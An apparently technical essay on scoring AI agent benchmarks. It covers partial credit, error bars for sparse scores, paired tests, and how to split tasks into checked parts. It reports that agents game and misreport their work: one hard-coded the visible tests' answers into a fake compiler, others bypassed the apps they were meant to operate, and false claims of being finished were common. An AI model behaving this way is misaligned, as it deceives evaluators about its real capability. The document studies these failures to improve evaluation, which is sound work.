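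Despite these results, partial credit may still be useful for a benchmark like ProgramBench. Few agents pass every test, so any differences between them have to show up below a full pass. Partial credit is most likely to help in that situation, as long as the agents differ in how much they complete. ALE-Bench has the opposite problem, because its best systems reach the reference almost every time.

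Raising the standard for a pass is the usual remedy for such a benchmark, but doing so on the same tasks can make the reward sparse again for weaker systems. With the contest winner as the reference, ALE-Bench separated the top ten models released in 2026 into two tiers, but 89% of the models from before 2026 scored zero on every problem. Using six pass marks per problem worked better, separating the older models into two tiers and the newer ones into three. With only 40 problems, though, any count above two tiers depends on how the researchers calibrated the test.

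Some benchmarks already measure more than they report. On 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test measures a quantity such as running time but reports only whether it meets a threshold. Dong and colleagues changed the tests for 13 of these tasks to print the quantity, then ran four models on them. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes and failures. On one task, all three passed in every run, but Opus typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times as fast. These results are strong evidence about individual tasks but not about the overall ranking, since each model had only three attempts per task.

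A score that separates systems may still not rank them by the skill being tested. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop or change course when an early result makes the planned analysis invalid. The average reward of 13 models ranged from 0.379 to 0.662, but each model was right on only 10% to 25% of the decisions where it should have stopped or changed course. The model with the best record on those decisions, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked eighth by reward. The reward also covers methods and numerical accuracy, so an agent can score well even if it usually fails to stop or change course when it should.

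### ProgramBench at two thresholds

In ProgramBench's May 2026 results, the scoring rule had little effect on the ranking. Counting almost resolved tasks instead of resolved ones broke ties between models but did not reverse the order of any pair.

The ranking can reverse once several models resolve tasks. A model that resolves 14 tasks and almost resolves 20 would rank above one that resolves 10 and almost resolves 40 by tasks resolved, but below it by tasks almost resolved. Finding such cases requires both measures from the same runs. Stanford's AIMS lab provides them in its *ProgramBench* database, which covers 12 models in 15 sets of agent runs.

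Comparing measures across leaderboards is riskier. Vals AI gives only one accuracy figure for each benchmark, and its apparent ProgramBench score of 7% for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from runs at "max" effort with fallback models for refusals. The official leaderboard may use a different scaffold, effort setting or refusal policy. If Fable 5.1 ranked higher for resolved tasks on one site than another model ranked for almost resolved tasks on the other, the difference could come from these settings as easily as from the scoring threshold.

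How a benchmark treats refusals is also a scoring rule, and it can change scores substantially. When Vals AI counted every task on which a fallback model helped as a failure, Fable 5.1's score fell from 85.02% to 79.03% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 22.90% to 10.69% on SRE Bench. On ProgramBench, where a fallback model may have helped on every task, the same rule could reduce its score from 7% to zero.

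## Testing whether a gap between two systems is real

Chance can reorder a leaderboard as easily as a new scoring rule can. When most runs score zero, the ranking may depend on two or three tasks, and the usual formula for error bars is least reliable.

### What a score of zero says about one system

Suppose a system solves none of 200 tasks, as all nine models did in the first results from *ProgramBench*. If its true success rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of scoring zero is

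upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a shortcut from medical statistics called the "rule of three". After no successes in *n* attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher success rate would have more than a 95% chance of solving at least one task. A zero on 200 tasks could therefore come from a system that never succeeds or from one that succeeds on one task in 67.

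The usual error bar misses this. It relies on a normal approximation, which treats the possible scores as a bell curve around the observed one:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / *n*)

When a system scores zero, the margin of error after the ± is also zero, as if the result were certain. After one success in 200, the interval extends below zero. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that these intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

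They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which both performed well on small samples. For *S* successes in *n* tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is

(*S* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*S*(*n* − *S*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

Its midpoint is roughly the score after adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, which keeps the interval from shrinking to nothing.

| Tasks solved, out of 200 | Score | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
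|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 14 | 7% | 3.5% to 10.5% | 4.2% to 11.4% |

The Wilson limit for zero successes is above 1.5% mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

The last row matches Claude Fable 5.1's apparent ProgramBench score, which Vals AI lists as 7.00% ± 1.81. The 1.81 is about one *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in a score. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so readers need to know which of the two a leaderboard reports.

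### Comparing two systems task by task

When two systems attempt the same tasks under an all-pass rule, the tasks that both solve or both fail say nothing about which system is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only system A solves and *c* the number that only system B solves. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss. The *p-value* is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one:

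*p* = 2 × (chance of at most min(*b*, *c*) heads in *b* + *c* tosses), up to a maximum of 1

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses this exact form of the test on 116 coding tasks to compare a model's own code with the code after a second model's review.

| Only A solves | Only B solves | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |

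Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05. By that standard, a system must solve at least six of the tasks in a 200-task benchmark (3%) to be significantly better than one that solves none.

GPT 5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 in resolved ProgramBench tasks, one to zero, proves nothing. Its lead in almost resolved tasks, 27 to 6, is much stronger evidence. The totals don't show how many of those tasks overlap, but the lead is statistically significant at either extreme. If GPT 5.5 almost resolved all six of Opus's tasks, it leads 21 to 0 on tasks that only one model almost resolved, and *p* is about one in a million. If it almost resolved none of them, it leads 27 to 6 and *p* is about 0.0003.

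Comparing many systems requires stronger evidence for each pair. Nine models form 36 pairs, so one or two pairs could easily look different by luck. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such tests, includes Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of 36 p-values to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. A split of six to nil is then not enough, and even the pair with the smallest p-value needs eleven to nil. Chandrahas applied the correction to nine models' scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. He had to use an unpaired test because only the models' total scores were public. A paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps.

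Partial credit also allows paired comparisons. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses McNemar's test for fully resolved tasks and a sign test for the share of target tests passed. The sign test compares the two systems' scores on each task, drops the ties and checks whether one system scores higher more often than chance would explain. It ignores the size of the differences. An analyst can account for size by using the average gap, whose standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

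Pairing helps most when the same tasks are hard for both systems, as they tend to be on ProgramBench. If the two systems' scores vary equally across tasks and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance (the squared standard error) of the gap.

### Why 154,000 checks can count as 400

With partial credit, 200 tasks with 770 checks each produce 154,000 results. Checks from the same task tend to pass and fail together, so an error bar that treats all the results as independent will be much too narrow.

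Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists use for data that come in related groups. Here, each task is a cluster of checks. If *n* is the total number of checks, *s*ᵢ the result of check *i*, *s̄* the average result and SE the ordinary standard error, then:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

The sum covers every pair of different checks *i* and *j* from the same task, and counts each pair in both orders. A pair adds to the error if both checks are on the same side of the average and reduces it if they are on opposite sides. If the checks are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel out.

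Suppose a system passes both checks of one task and fails both checks of another. The average is 0.5, and the ordinary standard error for four results is 0.25. Each of the four ordered pairs of results from the same task adds 0.25 to the sum, so the clustered standard error is √(0.0625 + 1/16), or about 0.35. Two independent results would give the same figure, because the second check of each task added no information.

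The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

When all clusters are the same size, a shorter formula gives nearly the same answer. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average. For *m* checks per task with correlation *r*:

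- design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*
- effective sample size = total number of checks / design effect

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and defines *r* as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, *r* is high.

With 770 checks per task and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 769 × 0.5 = 385.5. The effective sample size is 154,000 / 385.5, or about 400. At a mean pass rate of 50%, the 95% margin is therefore about 4.9 percentage points, not the 0.25 points that 154,000 independent checks would give. Writing more checks for the same tasks would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 200/*r*. (In the earlier feature-group model, where all tasks are equally hard, it is about 8,000, one for each feature.)

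*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports an even stronger effect in a benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance. Each rule produced about 45 questions, and results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. Thousands of questions therefore carried as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation widened the 95% margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate three leading models that scored within a point of each other.

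An effective sample size is only an approximation for calculating variance. Kaur warns against putting it into an exact formula for rare successes, which needs a whole number of independent attempts. For an all-pass score, counting tasks is simpler. Tasks can also form clusters, such as when many come from the same repository. *Same Model, Different Harness* also averages the differences within each repository and tests whether the repositories favour one system. With very few clusters, even clustered standard errors are unreliable. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered samples, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters gave intervals of the right width.

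### Fixed tasks or a sample of tasks

All these calculations treat the tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, which suits a claim that one system is better at rebuilding programs in general. If the question is only which system would score higher if both attempted the same 200 tasks again, the tasks are fixed and the only randomness comes from differences between runs.

Let *B* be the variance between tasks in the system's true success rate, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same task. For *T* independent tasks with *K* runs each:

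- variance of the score, if the tasks are a sample = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *T*
- variance of the score, if the tasks are fixed = *W* / (*K* × *T*)

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and a mean success rate of about 48%. The standard error of that mean was 7.3 percentage points when they treated the tasks as a sample from a larger set, and 2.0 points when they counted only the variation between runs. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure for a claim about tasks in general.

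The same distinction matters for a score of zero. If a system fails all five runs at each of 200 tasks, the upper bound on its average success rate on those tasks is 0.3%, down from 1.5% with one run per task. The bound for similar tasks in general can remain at 1.5%, because the system might reliably solve 1% of such tasks and the benchmark might happen to include none of them.

A one-task lead can also be real if the tasks are fixed. If system A solves a task in ten out of ten runs and system B in none, A is almost certainly better at that task. If the systems behave alike on every other task, A is also better on the benchmark as a whole. But this is only weak evidence of how they would compare on new tasks.

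Published confidence intervals often account only for variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 26 engineering tasks three times each, and its 95% interval with the tasks held fixed was 0.305 to 0.326. An interval this narrow shows that the score is repeatable on those tasks, but the score could still be quite different on another 26. Treating the tasks as a sample from a larger set gives a wider interval, though designers seldom choose tasks at random, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix. The wider interval is still better for most leaderboards, because their readers want to know how systems would perform on tasks beyond those listed.

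### When to add runs and when to add tasks

More runs help when a system's result on the same task often changes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per task for each configuration of model, scaffold and settings. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. If the set of tasks is treated as fixed and variation between runs is typical, detecting a two-point improvement 80% of the time would take about nine passes per system, and a one-point improvement about 36.

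Other systems are much more consistent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so the outcome varied on only 35. The variance between runs of the same task was 34% of the variance expected if all runs were independent and had the same success rate. Unlimited reruns could therefore reduce the standard error of the agent's estimated success rate on tasks in general by only about a fifth, compared with one run per task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ran five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks and received the same partial-credit score every time on 48.

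A small pilot with several runs per task can show which situation applies. Once *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*, further runs have little effect. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per task reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance. For the same total number of runs, new tasks therefore estimate general performance more precisely than repeats do, although they take work to write and check.

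Researchers must also avoid counting repeated runs of a task as new tasks. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) compares 500 pairs of runs, five for each of 100 tasks. McNemar's test treats the five pairs from each task as independent, so the paper also reports how many tasks improved or got worse.

Adding more tasks can't settle every comparison. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* and found that rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold were reliable, with coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. For rankings of the models themselves, the coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because many models did better in one scaffold than in another. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the model coefficients by less than 0.10, so claims about models require results from more scaffolds.

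### When partial credit narrows the interval

Suppose two systems each attempt 200 tasks once, and each task has ten checks. The first system passes 60% of checks on average and the second 55%. The table shows the expected gap between them, in percentage points, with its 95% margin. It uses the beta-binomial model for correlated checks and assumes that the two systems' scores on a task are independent.

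| Correlation between checks | Gap in all-pass score | Gap in mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 ± 1.3 | 5.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 ± 3.3 | 5.0 ± 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 ± 9.8 | 5.0 ± 9.2 |

If the checks were independent, the two systems would solve about 1.2 and 0.5 tasks on average. The all-pass rule cannot separate them, because its margin of error is more than three times the gap between their scores. With partial credit, the margin falls to about 60% of the gap, so the expected difference is significant.

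At a correlation of 0.9, a task's ten checks nearly always pass or fail together, so each task provides little more information than a single check would. Partial credit therefore has almost the same margin of error as the all-pass rule. Adding checks would narrow the margin noticeably only if they tested behaviours that can fail separately.

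## Dividing a task into parts that earn credit

To divide a task into parts that can fail separately, a designer has to answer four questions:

1. Does the agent earn credit for steps along the way, or only for what it leaves at the end?
2. Must it complete the parts in a set order, or may it take any route?
3. Does a program check each part, or does a judging model?
4. How fine are the parts?

Each choice can go wrong, usually in ways that a designer can detect with a few extra tests or by rereading saved runs.

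### AgentBoard's progress rate

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied an early form of partial credit for language-model agents, the *progress rate*, to nine kinds of task, including household chores in a text world, adventure games and online shopping. Many models of the time completed almost none of the harder tasks, so their success rates hardly differed.

After each action, the benchmark compares the current state with the goal. Some goals allow a direct comparison, such as between the agent's spreadsheet and the correct one. Write *f*(*s*, *g*) for the similarity between state *s* and goal *g*, from 0 to 1. For other goals, people divide the task into *K* subgoals, *g*₁ to *g*ₖ, and a regular expression (a rule for matching text) decides whether a state meets each one. The progress rate after step *t* is the best result so far:

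- with a direct comparison: *r*ₜ = the highest *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*) for any step *i* up to *t*
- with subgoals: *r*ₜ = the highest average of *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*₁), …, *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ) for any step *i* up to *t*

One task is to put a clean egg in the microwave. Its four subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. A subgoal presumably stays counted once met, because otherwise the agent would lose credit for taking the egg when it put the egg in the microwave.

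Subgoals can themselves be sparse. Ma and colleagues reused some tasks from ScienceWorld, a text world for simple experiments, but found its existing subgoals too sparse and unevenly weighted to reflect how well a model was doing, so they wrote new ones by hand.

### Credit during the run or at the end

The progress rate keeps the best result so far, so it never falls. An agent that cleans the egg and then throws it away keeps its 0.75. The score fairly reflects how far the agent got, but it can overstate what the user receives.

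*OSWORLD 2.0* grades only the final state of the computer, which it compares with each task's checkpoints. Its predecessor gave each task a pass or a fail, which worked for tasks that take a person about two minutes. The new tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and the designers thought pass-or-fail scoring was too coarse for work that long.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score |
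|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

(The first three agents could take several actions per step.) Partial credit is most useful near the bottom of this table. Sonnet completed about nine of the 108 tasks and MiniMax about five, a gap that chance could easily produce. Their partial scores differ by 19 points, which is about three standard errors even on the pessimistic assumption that every partial score was either 0 or 1. Near the top, partial credit hides a difference, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have almost the same partial score but Opus completed tasks more often.

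Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, also grade the final state, in 46 command-line tasks with a limit of 90 minutes. Each task has a small set of subtasks. If *r*ₖ is the score on subtask *k*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ₖ is its weight, then:

task score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Subtasks have equal weight by default. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a service responds on the right port. Others are matters of degree, such as how closely a reproduced measurement matches the original or what share of game levels the agent completes. Of 782 runs by 17 models, only 50 passed by scoring at least 0.95. Another 241 scored below 0.05. The remaining 491 were in between, including 90 near-passes that scored at least 0.75.

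A final grade doesn't show whether a run stalled early, was still improving when time ran out or destroyed its own work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark's time limit to three hours and graded the work every 30 minutes. It has 77 tasks, which 15 models attempted.

The average score rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. Of the 693 runs with a grade at 30 minutes, 267 later gained more than 0.05. The other 426 stayed within 0.05 of that grade or fell further, which can mean that the run stalled or that the task was already finished. Another count found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their grade at 30 or 60 minutes, and AgentBoard's rule would hide all of these losses. Most were in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position.

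The half-hourly grades also show how much a leaderboard's rankings depend on its time limit. Of the runs that passed, 42% did so after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. It needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than the second-placed GPT-5.6 Sol, but each step took 141 seconds.

Grading during a run can leave behind files that give away hidden answers or affect the next grade. Li and colleagues therefore kept the grader separate from the agent's processes, cleared the grader's records before the agent resumed, and searched successful runs for signs that the agent had read hidden material.

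The scaffold also checks the work whenever an agent says the task is finished, and restarts the agent if the claim is false. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes, and averaged 24 claims per run on the tasks it never solved. Across all models, 92% of these claims came in runs that never passed. The agent learns from each restart that something is still wrong, so the scores may be higher than if the first claim ended the run.

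### One route or any route

A fixed list of subgoals can penalise a good solution. If a second egg lay on the kitchen counter, an agent that used it would miss the credit for opening the fridge. Ma and colleagues avoided this by editing about 5% of their problems so that each goal had only one possible sequence of subgoals, though an agent could still take detours between subgoals.

That is practical in a small text world, but office work usually allows many routes. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore compares the final state with all the checkpoints and ignores the order in which the agent met them. Its designers still had to look for correct work that their checks would reject. Two people completed each task independently, and several strong agents attempted it, sometimes in ways its author had not foreseen. If correct answers could differ in harmless ways, such as formatting, the designers loosened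 the check. If they could not define the range of acceptable answers, they made the instructions more specific or dropped the task.

Anyone with saved runs can check for the same fault by reading those that reached the final goal but missed an intermediate part. If the work is good, the missed part was only one way of doing the task and should not earn separate credit.

Accepting any method has the opposite risk, because it also accepts shortcuts. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* asks for the shortest walking route, but a check of only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. Agents also bypassed the programs they were supposed to operate, for instance by changing system settings or calling hidden interfaces. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 45 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 27. Whether that matters depends on the benchmark's purpose. A user who wants a form submitted may not care how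 the agent did it, but a researcher studying how well agents use a mouse and screen needs to know.

Final-state checks can also miss damage that nobody thought to check for. One agent successfully uploaded a code project but included a secret key. *OSWORLD 2.0* tests for several kinds of harm like this on some tasks and reports them separately from the task score.

### Checks by a program or by a judging model

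A scoring program returns the same result each time, but it can check only what its author knew how to specify. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses programs where it can and a model for questions such as whether an email suits its context. The model answers yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade. Its answers account for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half the score on any task.

The designers checked the judges by having people grade three states from each of 20 tasks. Four judging models agreed with the human verdicts on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most often and became the official judge. Agreement was high, but it was measured on narrow questions about a final state that the judge can inspect.

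It is harder to add partial credit to old runs after the final state is gone. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, did this for SkillsBench, which tests whether written procedures called *skills* help agents with 87 tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. People write general rules for what counts as a valid checklist item.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the rules to each task's instructions and official tests. It does not see any runs or the reference solution, so it cannot tailor the items to them.
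3. A program rejects an item if its quotation from the instructions is not exact, if the official test it cites does not exist, or if it merely copies test code.
4. GPT-5.4 mini reads the record of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Tool output and file contents count as evidence, but the agent's own claims do not.

The score is the number of "yes" verdicts divided by the total number of "yes" and "no" verdicts. The checklists contain 713 items, with a median of eight per task. Official tests cover 82% of the items, so a benchmark designer who still has the final files could get more reliable results by running those tests and reporting each result.

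Letting the judge abstain avoids counting missing evidence as failure, but it can inflate the score of a run that leaves little evidence. If the judge can decide only two of eight items and marks both "yes", the run scores 1. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge could decide.

They used the checklists to compare 1,946 pairs of runs, one with a skill and one without. Both runs failed in 879 pairs, so the official score did not change. The checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of those pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Qin and colleagues present this as evidence that pass-or-fail scoring hides what skills do. The results show that failed runs differ a lot, but the skills may not be the cause. There were about 184 rises and 164 falls, an imbalance that chance would often produce. Two runs without a skill might differ just as much, and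 comparing such pairs would show how much of the change is ordinary variation.

The evidence from human graders is somewhat better. Five people assessed 96 runs of 12 tasks without seeing the official results. When they preferred one of two runs of the same task, the checklist score ranked that run higher 73.0% of the time. The figure was 61.3% for a judge that gave each run one overall score, and 56.9% for a set of five general questions used for every task. An older method that also writes a checklist for each task reached 69.1%, so much of the benefit may come from having task-specific items.

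Human graders and judging models can both mistake a convincing record for correct work. The human graders gave officially failed runs an average score of 7.88 out of 10, only about a point below runs that passed. In one run, the judging model found evidence in the record for all nine items, although the official tests had rejected the saved file. Qin and colleagues address this with a second version of the score that counts the official result as a tenth item, which lowers that run's score from 1 to 0.9.

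The problem was worse on SWE-bench Verified. Qin and colleagues compared a successful and an unsuccessful run for each problem. In 58 of the 74 pairs with enough evidence, the two runs had the same checklist score. Checklist items drawn from a bug report may omit the behaviour that separates a correct patch from a faulty one, and the record of a run may not show it. The method worked better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the successful run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs, lower in two and the same in the other 27.

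A designer can measure this weakness by planting false evidence. Qin and colleagues took 218 items that the judge had marked "yes" and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to "no" for 73.5% and to "abstain" for another 4.6%. It still gave credit for the remaining 22%, which is too many when its verdicts decide most of a score.

### How fine to make the parts

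The number of parts per task varies enormously between designs:

| Design | One part is | Parts per task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard's egg task | A subgoal | 4 |
| Qin and colleagues' checklists | A checklist item | 4 to 15, median 8 |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | A checkpoint | 27.25 on average |
| *ProgramBench* | A test | 224 to 14,645, median 770 |

Most runs still score zero if the parts are too coarse. If the parts are too fine, several may measure the same thing, like the six date checks in the invoice example. A designer can detect this overlap from the results, but not from the number of parts or their wording. For any two parts, the designer can count the runs that pass both, neither or only one.

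Suppose 40 runs attempt an expense claim:

| First part | Second part | Both pass | Both fail | Only first passes | Only second passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount correct on the form | Amount correct on the summary page | 22 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount correct on the form | Employee number correct | 14 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Receipt attached | Claim submitted | 12 | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The checks on the form and the summary page always give the same result, probably because the website copies the amount from one to the other, so they should count as one part. The amount and the employee number can each be wrong alone, so they deserve separate credit. In the last row, eight runs attached the receipt but did not submit the claim, and none submitted the claim without attaching the receipt. Attaching and submitting are stages of the work, and scoring them separately shows where agents stop.

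Stages have a drawback, since an agent that never attaches the receipt may still be capable of submitting a claim. *OSWORLD 2.0* deals with a similar problem by having analysts read the runs and label each difficulty in a task as "handled", "blocked" or "untested". A difficulty is "untested" if the agent bypassed it or failed before reaching it.

A designer can check the parts before any agent attempts the task by breaking the reference solution one behaviour at a time. Ideally, each break makes one part fail. If a break makes ten parts fail, those parts overlap, and if it makes none fail, the benchmark doesn't test that behaviour.

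*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives partial credit in six successive stages on 30 of its tasks, which require an agent to reproduce the behaviour of scientific or engineering software from examples. The models averaged 0.221 under pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with partial credit. Li and colleagues take the gap as a measure of the progress that pass-or-fail scoring discards. That is right only if the lower stages are real achievements, because the gap would also be large if any working program could pass the first three.

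Dividing a task more finely doesn't always help. Even with partial credit, no model scored above 0.2 on nine of the 77 tasks, and eight of those nine require the agent to find and repair faults in an existing analysis.

In the first version of the benchmark, seven models stopped working on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They may be right, but the models could also have lost credit to the same faulty check. Results for each subtask would show whether they all missed the same one.

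### Parts that an idle agent passes

Lenient checks affect scores more with partial credit than under an all-pass rule, because they add points to every run. Before the filter in *ProgramBench* was applied, a program that does nothing passed 18.5% of the tests, so a score of 20% would have been little evidence of progress. The filter cut that program's pass rate to 3.7%.

One of the weak tests checked only for a single asterisk in the output. Another accepted either of two answers, and a third ignored its own errors.

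ProgramBench compared four models' scores on tests written with and without the filter. The tests written without it were weaker, and pass rates on them were 20 to 30 percentage points higher, but the models' order was the same. On another benchmark, weak tests could also change the ranking, for instance if some agents often submit nothing and others submit programs that run but do little.

Running an idle agent on each task separately is useful because a low average can hide a few tasks that award half their credit for doing nothing. If the agent receives starter files, a designer should also submit those files unchanged. Qin and colleagues tried a version of the idle test on their checklists, and all four runs without any substantial work scored 0. This is reassuring, but four runs are very few.

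Some checks are supposed to pass when the agent does nothing, such as a check that it has not deleted other people's records. These checks should stay in the benchmark, but an agent should not earn points for them alone. They are better used as gates that an agent must pass to earn points for the rest of the task.

### Parts that the agent can see

If agents can run the checks while they work, they may write programs that satisfy those checks and little else. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has an average of 59 visible tests, which mostly test one feature at a time, and 93 hidden tests, which combine the same features. The measure is simple:

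gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The most blatant case involved a C compiler. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct results for the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same session, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

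Most gaps came from less deliberate failures. One database program handled selecting, joining, grouping and filtering data in separate pieces of code. Each piece worked alone, so the program passed every visible test. When a query combined them, the pieces could not share what they needed, and the program passed only 35% of the hidden tests. A benchmark that credits only separate features would rate this program as complete, so some parts of a task should test features in combination.

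The largest gaps occurred on the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's length, although length was a weak predictor (*R*² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent has optimised the score instead of the intended result. That definition is too broad because the hidden tests are also harder, so an agent that tries to combine the features and fails will also have a gap. To separate the two explanations, the researchers let agents see tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests required it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed.

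A cleaner way to detect memorised answers is to hold back tests of the same kind and difficulty as the visible ones. An agent that has built the feature should do about equally well on both sets. The software-reproduction tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* take roughly this approach, showing the agent six examples of the software's behaviour and grading it on three others. The first version also gives most of the credit for hidden cases. Its visible checks cover little more than file formats and simple examples, so an agent that passes only those earns a low score.

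## Combining the parts into one score

A designer who splits a task into parts must decide how much each part counts and which failures cancel the credit for the others. Suppose an agent has to change ten values in a customer's database record, and ten equally weighted checks each test one value. One run gets eight values right but misses a delivery note and enters the wrong bank account number, which the designer considers critical. It also changes two values in another customer's record. The all-pass rule gives this run 0, while other formulas give it up to 0.8.

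### Plain and weighted fractions

The simplest form of partial credit is the pass rate, here 0.8. A weighted version lets some checks count more than others. If check *i* has result *c*ᵢ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and weight *w*ᵢ:

With equal weights, the bank account number counts no more than the delivery note. If the bank check has a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1, the run's score falls to 8/14, or 0.57. Neither score reflects the damage to the other customer's record, because no check covers that record.

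Equal weights can also favour the worse of two results. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives two examples from grading written answers. In one, several style checks together outweigh the check for factual correctness. In the other, overlapping checks credit an answer more than once for the same recommendation.

### A bonus for finishing

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, combines the fraction with the all-pass rule. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, wanted to credit progress while strongly encouraging agents to finish. They gave each checkpoint points according to its importance and used the formula:

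score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × all-pass score

The example run gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. With ten equal checks, each of the first nine the agent passes adds 0.05, and the last one it passes adds 0.55, however trivial that check is.

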